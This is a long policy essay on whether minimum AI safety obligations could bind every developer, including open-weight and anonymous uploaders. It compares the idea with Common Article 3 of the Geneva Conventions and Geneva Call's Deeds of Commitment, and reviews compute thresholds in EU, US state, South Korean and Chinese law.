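# Whether minimum safety obligations can bind every AI developer, including unregistered and open-weight actors

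## What would a minimum safety floor for AI developers be?

A minimum safety floor for artificial intelligence (AI) is a short set of rules that would apply to everyone who develops or deploys an AI model, whatever their size, nationality or standing with a regulator. Most AI law instead places the heaviest safety duties on the few companies that train the largest models, often identifying them by a compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which a legal duty starts. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model automatically falls into the strictest class once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, the arithmetic steps a computer performs). *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) notes that the extra duties of this class apply to only a small number of models.

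Many people outside the large AI companies also handle AI models. Some developers publish their models for anyone to download, and firms, researchers and anonymous hobbyists then alter the copies and pass them on. A regulator may not know that these people exist. Whether one set of rules could bind them as well as the large companies depends partly on the rules, and partly on what it means to bind someone the regulator can't identify.

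### Weights and the people who hold them

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it responds to any input. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model and change it. Copying the weights costs almost nothing, even though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

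The developer of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude 4 or OpenAI's GPT-5, keeps the weights and lets other people use the model through a service such as a chat application. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, and the developer cannot recall the copies. People often call these models "open source", usually wrongly, because most developers who publish weights keep the training code and data to themselves, and some attach restrictive licences. The distinction matters legally because the AI Act exempts open-source models below the strictest class from some paperwork, but Mojica-Hanke and colleagues stress that putting a file on a public website is not enough to qualify. Open-weight models are also strong; in February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of them on prominent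 benchmarks.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. A model made by altering another developer's weights, through fine-tuning or any other method, is a derivative model. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research in which fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Many uses are ordinary, such as legal drafting, medical notes or work in a language that the big companies neglect. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards, which are measures meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help. Some safeguards, such as a trained habit of refusing, are part of the weights. Others are separate from the model, like a filter on incoming questions, and a person who runs a private copy can leave them off.

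Derivatives spread through hosting platforms, which store weights and let others download them. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues counted 3,030,698 public model repositories on Hugging Face, the largest platform, up to 2 September 2026. About eighteen months earlier, Williams and colleagues had cited a figure of over 900,000, and many of those already seemed to be modified versions of existing models.

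A developer is anyone who trains a model or changes its weights. A deployer is anyone who runs a model or offers it to others, whether or not they trained it. One party is often both, and a person who only types questions into someone else's chatbot is neither. Bengio and colleagues define an AI developer as an organisation, which excludes individuals, whereas Williams and colleagues include any actor who modifies another's model, even one who only writes software around it. A floor for everyone has to include individuals. It treats a person who only writes software around an unchanged model as a deployer. An unregistered actor is a developer or deployer whom no regulator has on file, from a small firm to an anonymous uploader.

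### A few rules for everyone, more by agreement

A minimum safety floor would be a few rules that bind every AI developer. Developers could also agree to further safety duties, such as outside testing or a common format for reporting incidents. This design follows Common Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions, under which every party to a civil war, including rebels, must follow minimum rules and should try to adopt more of the Conventions by special agreement.

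Other proposals partly resemble this one. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) recommends a framework convention on AI, a treaty with a wide scope and specific obligations on the issues where states already converge. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026) proposes a short binding core with a thicker layer of voluntary technical cooperation, which looks very close to a floor with fuller commitments on top. But its core covers only systems that took 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP to train and have also shown capabilities well beyond the earlier state of the art. Stauffacher takes the idea from banking reform after 2008, when governments agreed on shared standards for the banks whose failure would endanger the global system and left the rest to national supervisors.

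That restriction is attractive for a treaty between rival states because it leaves few systems to argue about. Stauffacher concedes that better algorithms make a fixed compute figure a poorer proxy for capability over time, and that capable models are moving out of the large data centres where a threshold regime can find them. The banking analogy also offers little help with copying, since a stranger can download an open-weight model, modify it and release it under another name, but cannot do this with a systemically important bank.

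The main argument for a floor that covers everyone is that if only large developers have duties, a person who fine-tunes one of their models can undo the safeguard that the law required of them. Williams and colleagues make this point but do not infer a universal rule from it. They think a one-size-fits-all approach is unlikely to work for such a large and varied group of developers, and they worry about the burden on start-ups. They would begin with duties on the original developer and later add duties for a subset of those who modify models. Much of their objection concerns expensive obligations, so it loses some of its force if the floor is short and inexpensive to comply with, but somebody still has to decide what the floor includes. Industry custom offers little guidance on that decision. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reports that there is no commonly adopted standard even for deciding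 when an advanced model should have open weights.

### Three meanings of "bind"

"This rule binds everyone" can be a claim about legal reach, ability to comply, or enforcement. A rule has legal reach over an actor if its terms cover that actor; a statute addressed to "any person" covers a teenager with a laptop as well as a company. Ability to comply requires knowledge of the rule and the model, and sometimes staff and money. A rule is enforceable against an actor if someone else can find the actor, establish the breach and impose a consequence.

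Whether a developer can comply with a rule is a separate question from whether the rule can be enforced against it. A foreign company with a large compliance department may be able to obey a rule that no court can enforce against it, while a small firm with a known address may be fined for omitting tests it could never have afforded. The law of armed conflict has long had the same problem. Sassòli (2010), in *Taking Armed Groups Seriously*, observes that this law binds armed groups and states equally, but that the mechanisms for implementing it remain geared mainly to states.

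The AI Act applies to some of the people who publish on Hugging Face, including, since August 2025, those who release general-purpose models, but few pages on the platform mention it. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues searched the platform's public repositories for mentions of the Act and found them on 1,394 of about 4.2 million description pages, or 0.033%. The low share proves little by itself. Many of the repositories may fall outside the Act or under its open-source exemption, a publisher can comply without naming the law, and the European Commission had gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only a month before the study's cut-off date.

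Of the 1,012 model pages that mentioned the Act, 955 made some claim about compliance or responsibility, typically in a sentence or a paragraph. Some owners passed the responsibility to their users. One owner declared a model exempt because its training had used less than 10²³ FLOP, but that threshold comes from the Commission's non-binding guidance and is not in the Act's definition. Even the question of whether the Act applies, which a lawyer might think easy, can be too hard for a person trying to answer it. Other users did little to police compliance. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found 15 discussions that alleged a violation, and a single user had opened ten of them.

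A rule can therefore apply to every developer in law even if it cannot be enforced against all of them. A legislator can extend a rule's legal reach by changing "provider" to "any person", but enforcement takes investigators and, often, the cooperation of platforms and foreign courts. A rule that nobody can enforce against a given uploader may still have some effect, for instance by giving a hosting platform a reason to remove the upload. But that achieves less than binding the uploader and should be described separately.

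### Four actors on whom to test a rule

Abstract talk of "every developer" hides how different these people are. Four fictional actors make the differences easier to see.

- **A** is a large company with a closed model. It has lawyers, safety researchers and a known address, and it can cut off a customer who misuses the service.
- **B** is a company that trains a capable model and publishes the weights. It is about as well staffed as A, but it has its offices and its money in another country.
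- **C** is a firm of ten people. It downloads B's weights, fine-tunes them for medical note-taking and sells the derivative to clinics. The tax office knows C; no AI regulator has it on file.
- **D** is an anonymous person who takes the same weights from B, trains away the model's refusals and uploads the altered copy to a hosting platform under a pseudonym.

Regulators have concentrated on companies like A, which makes sense because they generally have the resources to reduce risks. B could run the same tests as A before publication, but afterward it has no customer accounts to close.

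C poses a different problem because it may do harm unintentionally. It may know little about how B trained the model, and Williams and colleagues cite an experiment in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data weakened a model's safety training. With D, an investigator does not know whom to ask. But D depends on B publishing its weights. To do the same with A's model, D would need stolen or leaked weights, and as of December 2025 Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of that kind.

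### Prohibitions and duties to act

Whether C or D can obey a rule depends heavily on the rule's form. Williams and colleagues distinguish prohibitions, which are obligations to avoid "risk-producing" activities, from duties to act, which are obligations to undertake "risk-reducing" ones. A ban on fine-tuning a model with data about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials is a prohibition. Their duties to act include registering with an authority, keeping documentation up to date, testing the modified model and producing a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Existing law uses both forms. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the AI Act prohibits certain manipulative or exploitative uses of AI and requires deployers of high-risk systems to take technical and organisational measures to ensure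 they use them as instructed.

Prohibitions usually cost little to obey. All four actors can refrain from training a model on nerve-agent data, and D would spend nothing to do so. A safety case requires more expertise. A can assign a team to it, while C would have to pay for outside expertise that may be scarce. Williams and colleagues warn that small developers facing high compliance costs might leave the market, or might ignore the rule if they lack the resources or think enforcement is unlikely.

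However, a rule's wording is a poor guide to how much work it requires. A developer cannot be confident of obeying the prohibition "Do not release a model that could help someone build a biological weapon" without testing the model, so the prohibition contains a duty to act. C would have a similar problem with a ban on removing safeguards, because it might remove one by accident. Adding the word "knowingly" would protect C, but it would also protect careless developers. Williams and colleagues try to limit that protection by proposing duties for developers who alter safeguards intentionally or knowingly, and also for those with other reasons to believe that their changes could have created an unacceptable risk. Their proposal covers only derivatives of models that the law already regulates, so it is narrower than a floor.

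Some duties to act, however, require little work. The developer of a general-purpose model that qualifies for the AI Act's open-source exemption must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, which takes far less work than a safety case. Registration might only require C to fill in a form, but it would require D to give up anonymity, a burden unrelated to staff or money.

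A legislator could also scale duties to each actor's means. *Should the obligations of states and armed groups under IHL really be equal?* (Sassòli, Shany and Provost, 2011) debates this for armed groups under international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of war. Sassòli argues for a sliding scale and Shany argues against it. For AI, a sliding scale would spare C from having to make a safety case, but it would also give A a reason to move risky work into a small subsidiary. Williams and colleagues similarly fear that a company might fine-tune through a separate firm if the rules bound only the original developer.

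Prohibitions that are easy to follow are therefore the first candidates for a floor, because all four actors can obey them. That does not make them easier to enforce. If D ignores the ban on nerve-agent data, someone still has to notice the upload, work out what the model can do and identify the person behind the pseudonym.

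## How does the law of war bind groups that never agreed to it?

Only states can join the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which protect wounded soldiers, the shipwrecked, prisoners of war and civilians. Rebels had no vote when governments adopted the treaties, but Common Article 3, which appears in all four, also binds rebels. *Key Common Provisions and Protection of Civilians in the 2025 Commentary*, a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, describes the article as the only universally applicable treaty provision that sets minimum protections in civil wars.

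### What the article requires

Common Article 3 covers armed conflicts "not of an international character" on the territory of a state that has joined the Conventions, which today means any state. In such a conflict, "each Party to the conflict shall be bound to apply, as a minimum" a short list of rules. "Each Party" includes both a government and the people trying to overthrow it. Lawyers treat this as part of a wider principle, described in *Equality of belligerents between States and armed groups*, that the rules apply equally to every side, whether or not it had a legal right to use force. For example, a government may not torture a captured rebel even if the rebellion is illegal.

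The list protects people who take no active part in the fighting, including fighters who have surrendered or whom wounds, sickness or detention have put out of action. All parties must treat them humanely, without distinction by race, religion, sex, wealth or similar criteria. Four kinds of act are forbidden at any time and in any place:

- violence to life and person, in particular murder, mutilation, cruel treatment and torture;
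- the taking of hostages;
- outrages upon personal dignity;
- sentences and executions without a prior judgment by a regularly constituted court that gives the accused the essential guarantees of a fair trial.

The article adds one plain duty to act, which is to collect and care for the wounded and sick.

Most of these rules are easy to obey. A band of forty fighters with no budget can refrain from taking hostages. The rule about courts is harder, because a group needs a proper court before it can punish anyone, and a group without one can comply only by passing no sentences. Like some of the AI rules discussed earlier, this rule is worded as a prohibition but partly requires action. Care for the wounded requires medicine and people, and the article sets no standard for how much a poor group must provide.

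The article has three further provisions. First, an impartial humanitarian body, such as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), may offer its services to the parties. Second, the parties "should further endeavour" to bring more of the Conventions into force between them by special agreement. The word "should" makes this an encouragement, so a party that declines breaks no rule. The parties to the war in Bosnia and Herzegovina made such an agreement in May 1992 at the ICRC's invitation, but atrocities continued for another three years. Third, applying the article does not affect the parties' legal status.

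### Why governments wanted the last clause

Before 1949, the Geneva treaties covered only wars between states. Governments regarded waging war as a sovereign power, and as the ICRC's *Commentary of 2016 Article 3* (2016) explains, they thought that extending the law of war to rebels would raise the rebels' standing. They had good reason to think so, because under an older doctrine a government could recognise its internal opponents as "belligerents", which made the laws of war apply between the two sides. Few governments did this, since it meant admitting that the violence at home had become a matter for international law. Foreign states were also reluctant to recognise rebels, because doing so offended the government concerned and brought the duties of neutrality.

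The ICRC and governments considered several answers to this question in the drafts of the late 1940s. In 1946 the ICRC suggested inviting both sides of a civil war to declare that they would apply the principles of the Convention on the wounded, provided the other side did so too. The national Red Cross societies preferred to presume that the Convention applied unless one side expressly refused, because they thought no state or insurgent body would dare announce publicly that it meant to disregard the laws of humanity. Government experts restored the condition of reciprocity in 1947. The ICRC then removed it from its own draft, because either side could always allege that the other had broken some clause. The ICRC also stated in that draft that the duties would not depend on the parties' legal status or affect it. A delegation had recommended a similar clarification the year before.

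At the diplomatic conference of 1949, some governments wanted no rule on civil wars, others wanted to regulate all of them, and a third group would accept rules only for strictly defined situations. A committee narrowed the choice to applying the Conventions in full to a few kinds of civil war or applying a few provisions to every civil war. A French proposal for a limited but distinct set of rules moved the committee toward the second option, and the conference adopted the resulting article by 34 votes to 12, with one abstention.

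AI legislators face much the same choice as the states that negotiated the 1949 Geneva Conventions, which could apply the full rules to some civil wars or a few basic rules to all of them. The AI Act's strictest class follows the first approach. Minimum obligations for every developer would follow the second, which in 1949 required the rules to be few and general.

The clause on status made that bargain acceptable. A government could treat captured rebels humanely without conceding that they were anything but criminals, and it could still try them for treason. The drafters accepted the drawback that rebels who keep every rule gain no immunity, and so have less reason to keep them. The clause has not ended governments' fears. Turkey consistently opposed humanitarian contact with the Kurdistan Workers' Party on the ground that it would confer legitimacy (Bongard 2008, *Engaging Armed Non-state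 Actors in a Landmine Ban*). Burra (2026), in *The adoption of the 1949 Geneva Conventions*, criticises the settlement from the opposite direction. He accepts that Common Article 3 was an important advance, but argues that it carried forward earlier exclusions rooted in colonial ideas of sovereignty.

### Four explanations of why rebels are bound

There is more agreement that Common Article 3 binds armed groups than about why it does. Bundesstiftung Friedensforschung (2025), a German foundation for peace research, still considers it unresolved how exactly the law binds them. There are four competing answers.

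According to the first explanation, a state that joins a treaty accepts it for everyone on its territory, much as its parliament legislates for people who voted against the government. This fits the treaty's wording, which ties the rules to the territory of a member state, and it covers every group, whether or not the group agrees. But rebels deny the authority of the government whose signature is supposed to bind them, so the argument is unlikely to persuade them. And if their duties came only from the state's power over its population, it is unclear why the state could not cancel those duties with a new statute.

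One explanation is customary law, which consists of rules that states follow in practice and accept as law. It applies even to states that never ratified the treaty in question. Bundesstiftung Friedensforschung notes that custom is often the only framework common to all parties in a war. But states made the custom, and it is unresolved whether armed groups can take part in making it, so rebels can still object that they had no say. Custom also explains the law now better than it explains the law in 1949, when the conference adopted Common Article 3. The ICRC describes the article as one of the first provisions of international law on a matter that states had considered exclusively their own affair, so there was probably little custom to bind rebels at the time.

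Other lawyers argue that a group controlling territory takes on a government's duties because it acts as one, by taxing people, running prisons and policing roads. This does not fit well as a general explanation. ICRC (2025) found that 92 armed groups, or 25% of those in its survey, fully controlled territory and another 138, or 37%, contested it. It reports neither for the remaining groups, more than a third of the total, and Common Article 3 makes no exception for them. When states wanted to make territorial control a condition, in the Second Additional Protocol of 1977, they wrote it into the text.

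The last answer, the group's own consent, cannot explain why a group that refuses is still bound, which is the case a minimum rule exists for. The drafting history is also evidence against this answer. A 1946 version let a party opt out by announcement, but the article that governments adopted has no opt-out. Still, many armed groups do promise to respect humanitarian rules, and their opponents and their own members can hold them to those promises.

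Only the first two explanations cover every group, and each has a gap. Territorial control and consent are better explanations of why some groups comply than of why all groups are bound. A group that governs a province has something to lose by being brutal, and a group that has made a public promise can be embarrassed by breaking it.

Breaches of Common Article 3 such as murder, torture and hostage-taking are war crimes, so a court can try the individual fighters who committed them without deciding how their group came to be bound. EJIL: Talk! stresses that states outside a civil war must not contribute to violations and must do what they reasonably can to prevent them. The law therefore also puts pressure on an armed group through those who supply it.

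### Who falls below the threshold

Common Article 3 applies only in an armed conflict, a term it does not define. In 1995 the international criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia gave the usual test: protracted armed violence between a government and organised armed groups, or between such groups. The group must be organised and the fighting must be intense. Even a very violent riot fails this test because a crowd has no command structure, and a single bombing by a disciplined cell fails it because the violence is not protracted. The state deals with both under ordinary criminal law, within the limits of human rights law, as it does with a lone attacker, however many people he kills.

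The test depends on the facts, unlike the old recognition of belligerency, which depended on the government's choice. A government therefore cannot prevent the article from applying by refusing to call the violence a war. The ICRC's *How is the term armed conflict defined in international humanitarian law* cites a similar contrast for wars between states, where "armed conflict" is a more flexible and objective concept than declared war.

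Deciding who belongs to an organised group can be hard when several groups fight together. In 2025 the ICRC published an updated Commentary on the Fourth Geneva Convention, which the ICRC's *Protecting civilians in good faith* describes as an interpretive tool for judges, military lawyers and others who apply the Convention. Fortin's *If it ain’t broke, don’t fix it* explains how the Commentary treats coalitions. If groups coordinate closely enough, one may add up the violence between each of them and their common opponent to decide whether the fighting is intense enough for the law of war to apply. A shared ideology is not enough, and the groups need things like a structure for coordination, shared operational tasks, common procedures and joint operations. Fortin says there is very little legal precedent for this, and she isn't fully convinced that applying the law of war more readily is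 good for civilians.

The 2025 Commentary also confirms that a private company can be a party to a civil war if it meets the same criteria as other organised groups. Fortin calls this hugely significant because lawyers had been uncertain whether and how the law of war binds companies, and because business is gaining influence over armed conflict, for instance through military AI. The change is limited, however, because a commentary is guidance and the criteria are still those for rebels. A mercenary company that fights a long campaign under its own commanders might meet them, but the fictional company A, which sells access to a closed model, falls far short.

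A company's managers can face trial even if the company itself never becomes a party. EJIL: Talk! describes how prosecutors charged two directors of the Swedish company Lundin Oil with complicity in war crimes in Sudan between 1997 and 2003. Their trial in Stockholm began in September 2023 and was still running in 2026. Such a prosecution needs defendants whom the court can identify and reach, and these two men had submitted to its jurisdiction. The case also took more than twenty years to reach this point.

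### Deeds of Commitment

Armed groups cannot join treaties, but they can make promises of their own. Geneva Call, a Swiss non-governmental organisation, began collecting such promises in 2000, soon after states agreed on the Ottawa Convention banning anti-personnel mines. Armed groups were by then the main users of these mines, according to Bongard, but they could not join the convention, so Geneva Call drew up a parallel document for them to sign.

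Geneva Call's *What are the Deeds of Commitment?* page lists five of these documents, on mines, the protection of children, sexual violence, health care and starvation. Geneva Call accepts a signature only if the group has a chain of command that can carry orders to every level and Geneva Call's staff have unimpeded access to the group's territory. The group must accept the Deed as written. Its political and military leaders sign at a ceremony in Geneva's city hall, Geneva Call countersigns, and the cantonal government keeps a copy. Legally, the Deed is a unilateral declaration by the group. It is not a special agreement under Common Article 3, because the group's enemy is not a party to it. It also repeats the reassurance in the 1949 Geneva Conventions that the group's legal status does not change.

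After a group signs the Deed, it and Geneva Call work from an implementation plan. The group must issue any new orders and provide any training the plan calls for by the agreed dates. Geneva Call visits to verify compliance, and first did so in 2002 with the Moro Islamic Liberation Front in the Philippines. When it confirms a violation, it raises the matter confidentially with the group's leadership and urges a remedy. It reserves public exposure and repudiation of the Deed for the worst cases, and says none has ever occurred. This could mean that signatories generally correct violations, or that Geneva Call is reluctant to lose access to a group by denouncing it.

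Geneva Call's *About us* reports that by January 2019 the organisation had engaged more than 120 armed groups and de facto authorities since 2000, and that more than 60 of them had signed at least one Deed. One signatory, the Polisario Front of Western Sahara, had destroyed its last 2,485 stockpiled mines, bringing its total to 20,493. Geneva Call's *Preserving Humanity on All Fronts* (2026) reports that in 2025 alone the organisation engaged 186 groups, secured 15 new written commitments in six countries and carried out nine comprehensive reviews of existing ones. Many of the new commitments were narrower declarations on particular themes, which Geneva Call regards as a possible first step toward a Deed, so the 15 can't simply be added to the number of Deeds.

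### Did signing change what groups did?

Geneva Call's own reviews are mostly favourable. Bongard, who worked for the organisation, counted 35 signatories of the mine ban and found that they had mostly complied and that nearly all had cooperated with monitoring. He also reported failures. Some leaders struggled to get their rank and file to meet every obligation, a few groups had neither declared nor destroyed their stocks, and renewed fighting in Somalia in 2006 kept inspectors from reaching the mines. Others were unable to clear mines because they lacked the money, equipment or trained people, a problem that signing the ban does not solve.

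More recent reports contain concrete results. Geneva Call's *Pathways to Hope* (2025) attributes several changes to two Deeds signed in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2024: groups left schools they had occupied, dismantled illegal roadblocks and released 46 children formerly associated with them. The claims concern things that people on the ground could see, but Geneva Call is reporting on its own work and does not compare these groups with ones that did not sign.

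Myanmar shows why such a comparison matters. A summary of Geneva Call's 2025 report, *Preserving humanity on all fronts*, mentions an external evaluation that found measurable improvements in knowledge and behaviour there. *Landmine casualties hit 4-year high, driven by conflicts in Syria, Myanmar* (The Star, 2025) reports that the Landmine Monitor recorded more than 2,000 mine incidents in Myanmar in 2024, the most of any country, and attributed this to increased use by both the army and armed groups. Both findings can be true, because the national figure does not separate signatories from other groups and the evaluation covered civilian protection more broadly than mines.

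Gleditsch, Hug and colleagues tried to make the comparison statistically in *International Conventions and Non-State Actors*, but selection made this difficult. If groups sign only after they have given up mines, signatories will look well behaved even though signing changed nothing. The Sudan People's Liberation Movement/Army, the first group to sign, had already stopped using mines. Selection could also create the opposite bias, because Geneva Call mainly approaches groups that have used mines, so its signatories might start out worse than the rest.

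The researchers began with a simple model in which a party that has signed avoids a military disadvantage, *w*, if it keeps using mines, but risks damage to its reputation, *c*, if monitors expose it. It keeps its promise when *c* is greater than *w*. Governments and rebels do not know each other's *c*, so each has to guess whether the other's signature is sincere.

Gleditsch and colleagues paired each government with each armed group that had fought it, in countries where Geneva Call was active, and followed the pairs through 2009, some from as early as 2000. They used 266 of the resulting 666 pair-years to estimate armed groups' mine use. They first compared signatories with non-signatories, accounting for group size, territorial control and whether fighting was under way, and found no difference in mine use. They then jointly estimated whether the government joined the Ottawa Convention,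 whether the group signed the Deed, and whether the group used mines. In this model, signing reduced mine use (coefficient −1.015, standard error 0.466).

For a group that would otherwise have had an even chance of using mines in a given year, a coefficient of that size lowers the chance to about 15%. The 95% confidence interval is very wide, from about 3% to about 46%, so the true effect could be large or barely noticeable.

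The two results fit together if the groups that signed were otherwise more inclined to use mines than those that did not. The Deed would then have reduced their mine use to the level of the other groups, so a plain comparison would show no effect. This is evidence against the suspicion that Geneva Call merely collects signatures from groups that were already willing to give up mines, though there are good reasons not to put great weight on it. The correction depends on how well the model predicts which groups sign, and the model relies partly on whether a group had signed by the year before. The measure of mine use also includes improvised bombs that a fighter sets off by remote control, which the Deed does not ban.

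For governments, the pattern was the opposite. In the simple comparison, states that joined the Ottawa Convention used fewer mines. When the model accounted for the decision to join, the estimated effect moved only from −0.647 to −0.547, but its standard error nearly doubled. Gleditsch and colleagues conclude that the effect disappears, which is a little too strong, because it mainly became less certain.

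Signing probably changed the conduct of some armed groups, but the size of the change is not known. Groups could also change by other routes. The Colombian guerrilla group FARC, which had refused to sign for years, began to remove its mines in 2015 as part of a peace process. This evidence concerns a promise that groups made in addition to their minimum duties, so it does not measure how well they obey Common Article 3 itself.

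### What carries over to AI, and what does not

Common Article 3 is a useful comparison for AI, though it places no duties on AI developers as such. The comparison fits some of the four fictional actors better than others.

The law of war's equal rules would suit AI developers well, and one short list could bind the large company A, the foreign publisher B, the ten-person firm C and the anonymous uploader D. The drafters' decision to drop reciprocity is also worth copying, because otherwise any developer could excuse its own breach by pointing to a competitor's.

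A floor for AI would also need something like the clause on legal status. Without it, a regulator might hesitate to write rules for anonymous uploaders for fear of seeming to permit anonymous uploads, and companies might advertise compliance as if it were official approval. The rules could provide that obeying them confers no licence and no defence against other laws. D would then have a duty not to train a model on nerve-agent data, but would gain no right to publish the altered model.

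For fuller commitments, a Deed is a closer model than a special agreement, because a developer has no enemy to negotiate with and can make a promise alone and let an outside body check it. Geneva Call's conditions for a signature are a useful standard for the voluntary commitments AI companies already make. Somebody in charge must be able to make the organisation keep the promise, and monitors must be able to get in. A and B could meet both conditions, and C probably could if the monitoring were cheap.

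The legal basis is easier to establish for AI than for civil war. C does not dispute that its own parliament can make laws for it, so the first of the four explanations applies without the objection that rebels raise. B is harder to bind because it is in another country, but that is a problem of jurisdiction and has little to do with consent.

The comparison is weakest for D. Common Article 3 was never meant for lone individuals, who fall below its threshold and are left to ordinary criminal law, so a floor that included D would go further than the precedent does. The methods that have worked on armed groups are also unavailable for D. Geneva Call can talk to a commander who gives orders and may want recognition abroad, but D gives orders to nobody and seeks no recognition. In the model above, *c* is close to zero for D because exposure damages only a pseudonym that D can replace in a minute,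 while *w* is the loss of the altered model that D set out to make.

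## Which developers do AI safety laws bind, and which do they leave out?

AI safety laws have thresholds too, and the anonymous uploader D falls below nearly all of them. Legislators in Europe, South Korea and several American states mostly regulate developers based on how much computation went into a model, and the American laws add a revenue test. China's rules instead apply to developers that offer a service to the public. The large company A meets all of these tests if it does business in all of these places. Whether the laws cover B, which publishes its weights, depends on the size of its model. Most of the duties don't apply to the ten-person firm C.

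### Estimating a model's compute

Developers of large models seldom publish how much computation they used, so outsiders usually estimate it with a simple formula:

compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that make up the weights, and tokens are the fragments of words in the training text. The formula multiplies by six because, for every token, each parameter takes part in about two operations while the model makes its prediction and about four more while the training software works out how to correct it. The formula counts only active parameters because many recent models use just part of their weights on any one token.

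Suppose B trained a model with 30 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × (30 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²), or 5.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The thresholds that recur in the laws are 10²³, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. B's model used 54 times the first, a little over half of the second and about 5% of the third. With the same training data, B would need about 56 billion active parameters to cross 10²⁵ and about 556 billion to cross 10²⁶.

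C then fine-tunes the model on 100 million tokens of medical notes, which takes 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 1/300,000 of the compute used in B's training run. If a chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, B's final run costs about $7.5 million and C's about $25. D's run, which trains the model to stop refusing requests, could easily be smaller than C's.

The formula is rough. It leaves out failed runs and the computation used to generate artificial training data, so a developer close to a threshold could argue about which side it is on. Of the fictional developers here, only B might be close enough for that to matter, and only under the European rules.

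### The European Union

The AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, roughly the company that develops it and puts it on the European market. Every provider must document the model for regulators and for firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model is trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes that it poses "systemic risk", and its provider must also evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. The European AI Office, which supervises these rules, can exempt a model above the threshold from these additional duties or apply them to one below it, according to a comparison of frontier AI laws updated in July 2026 by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

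B's model was trained with well over the 10²³ FLOP that the Commission's guidance sets for general-purpose models, and it can do many different tasks, so B is a provider.

Publishing the weights helps B a little. Article 53 of the Act waives the two documentation duties if the licence lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model and the developer publishes the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use. B would still have to meet the other two duties. If B had trained on twice as many tokens, its model would have reached 1.08 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and B would have lost the exemption and had to meet the full set of duties, however open its licence.

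Under the Commission's guidance, someone who modifies another developer's model also becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For B's model, a third is 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. C used 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, 100,000 times less, and would have to fine-tune on 10 trillion tokens to qualify. If B kept its compute secret, the threshold would instead be a third of 10²³ FLOP, and C would still be below it by a factor of about 1,800.

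This test suits C, which should not have to produce a model developer's paperwork just because it adapted a model for clinics. It suits D much less well, because the amount of computation in a modification is a poor measure of the danger it creates. Removing a model's refusals takes very little computation. The same fraction applies to models with systemic risk, so D could strip the safeguards from the most capable open-weight model in the world without becoming its provider. The Act also applies only to models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not they are free of charge, so it may not cover D, a hobbyist with no commercial purpose.

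The guidance does not bind courts, which could read the Act more broadly. Other parts of the Act, including its list of prohibited practices, do not depend on compute. But neither C nor D currently has duties under the rules specific to general-purpose models.

### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed laws on the most advanced models. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to developers who have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Most of its duties apply only if the developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 use the same compute and revenue thresholds and take effect on 1 January 2027.

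A developer above 10²⁶ FLOP but below the law's revenue threshold has few duties under SB 53, chiefly reporting critical safety incidents and telling relevant staff about their whistleblower protections. A large developer must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and report on its risk assessments when it releases a new model. METR points out that the company's own framework is then legally binding, with fines in California of up to $1 million per violation.

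The newer laws go a little further for the same companies. New York requires incident reports within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days, and makes large developers register by filing a disclosure statement with the state. Illinois requires a similar filing every year, with a penalty of $1,000 a day for operating without one. From 2028, it will also require a yearly independent audit of whether the developer followed the required procedures, but not of whether its models are safe.

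These registers will list companies that any regulator could already name, so registration does not solve the problem of unregistered actors. B would have no duty under the three laws unless its model used about nineteen times as much compute. C and D have no duties under those laws with this model.

Few models exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, though nobody outside the companies knows exactly how many. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of state and international rules, reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI was tracking three models above 10²⁶ FLOP and around fifteen more between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. This count includes only models whose compute someone has been able to estimate, so it probably misses some of the newest. It still gives an idea of how much the choice of threshold matters, since the European threshold of 10²⁵ covered about six times as many models as the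 American threshold of 10²⁶.

The revenue test creates another gap. A start-up with $2 billion from investors and no customers could train one of the world's largest models and be subject to only the lighter duties.

### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, sets a compute threshold for its safety duties but not for its transparency duties. The safety duties, such as identifying and reducing risks over a model's lifetime, apply from 10²⁶ FLOP, a figure set in the Act's implementing decree. The transparency duties require any business that offers generative AI to tell users so and to label what the system produces. The Act's definition of an AI business includes individuals as well as companies, so C would have to comply if it sold its product in Korea. D probably would not have to, because it runs no business.

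China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China, with no compute or revenue threshold. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. A small start-up with a public chatbot may therefore have to file, while a company that uses a very large model only internally does not. Unlike the American laws, the measures control political content as well as safety.

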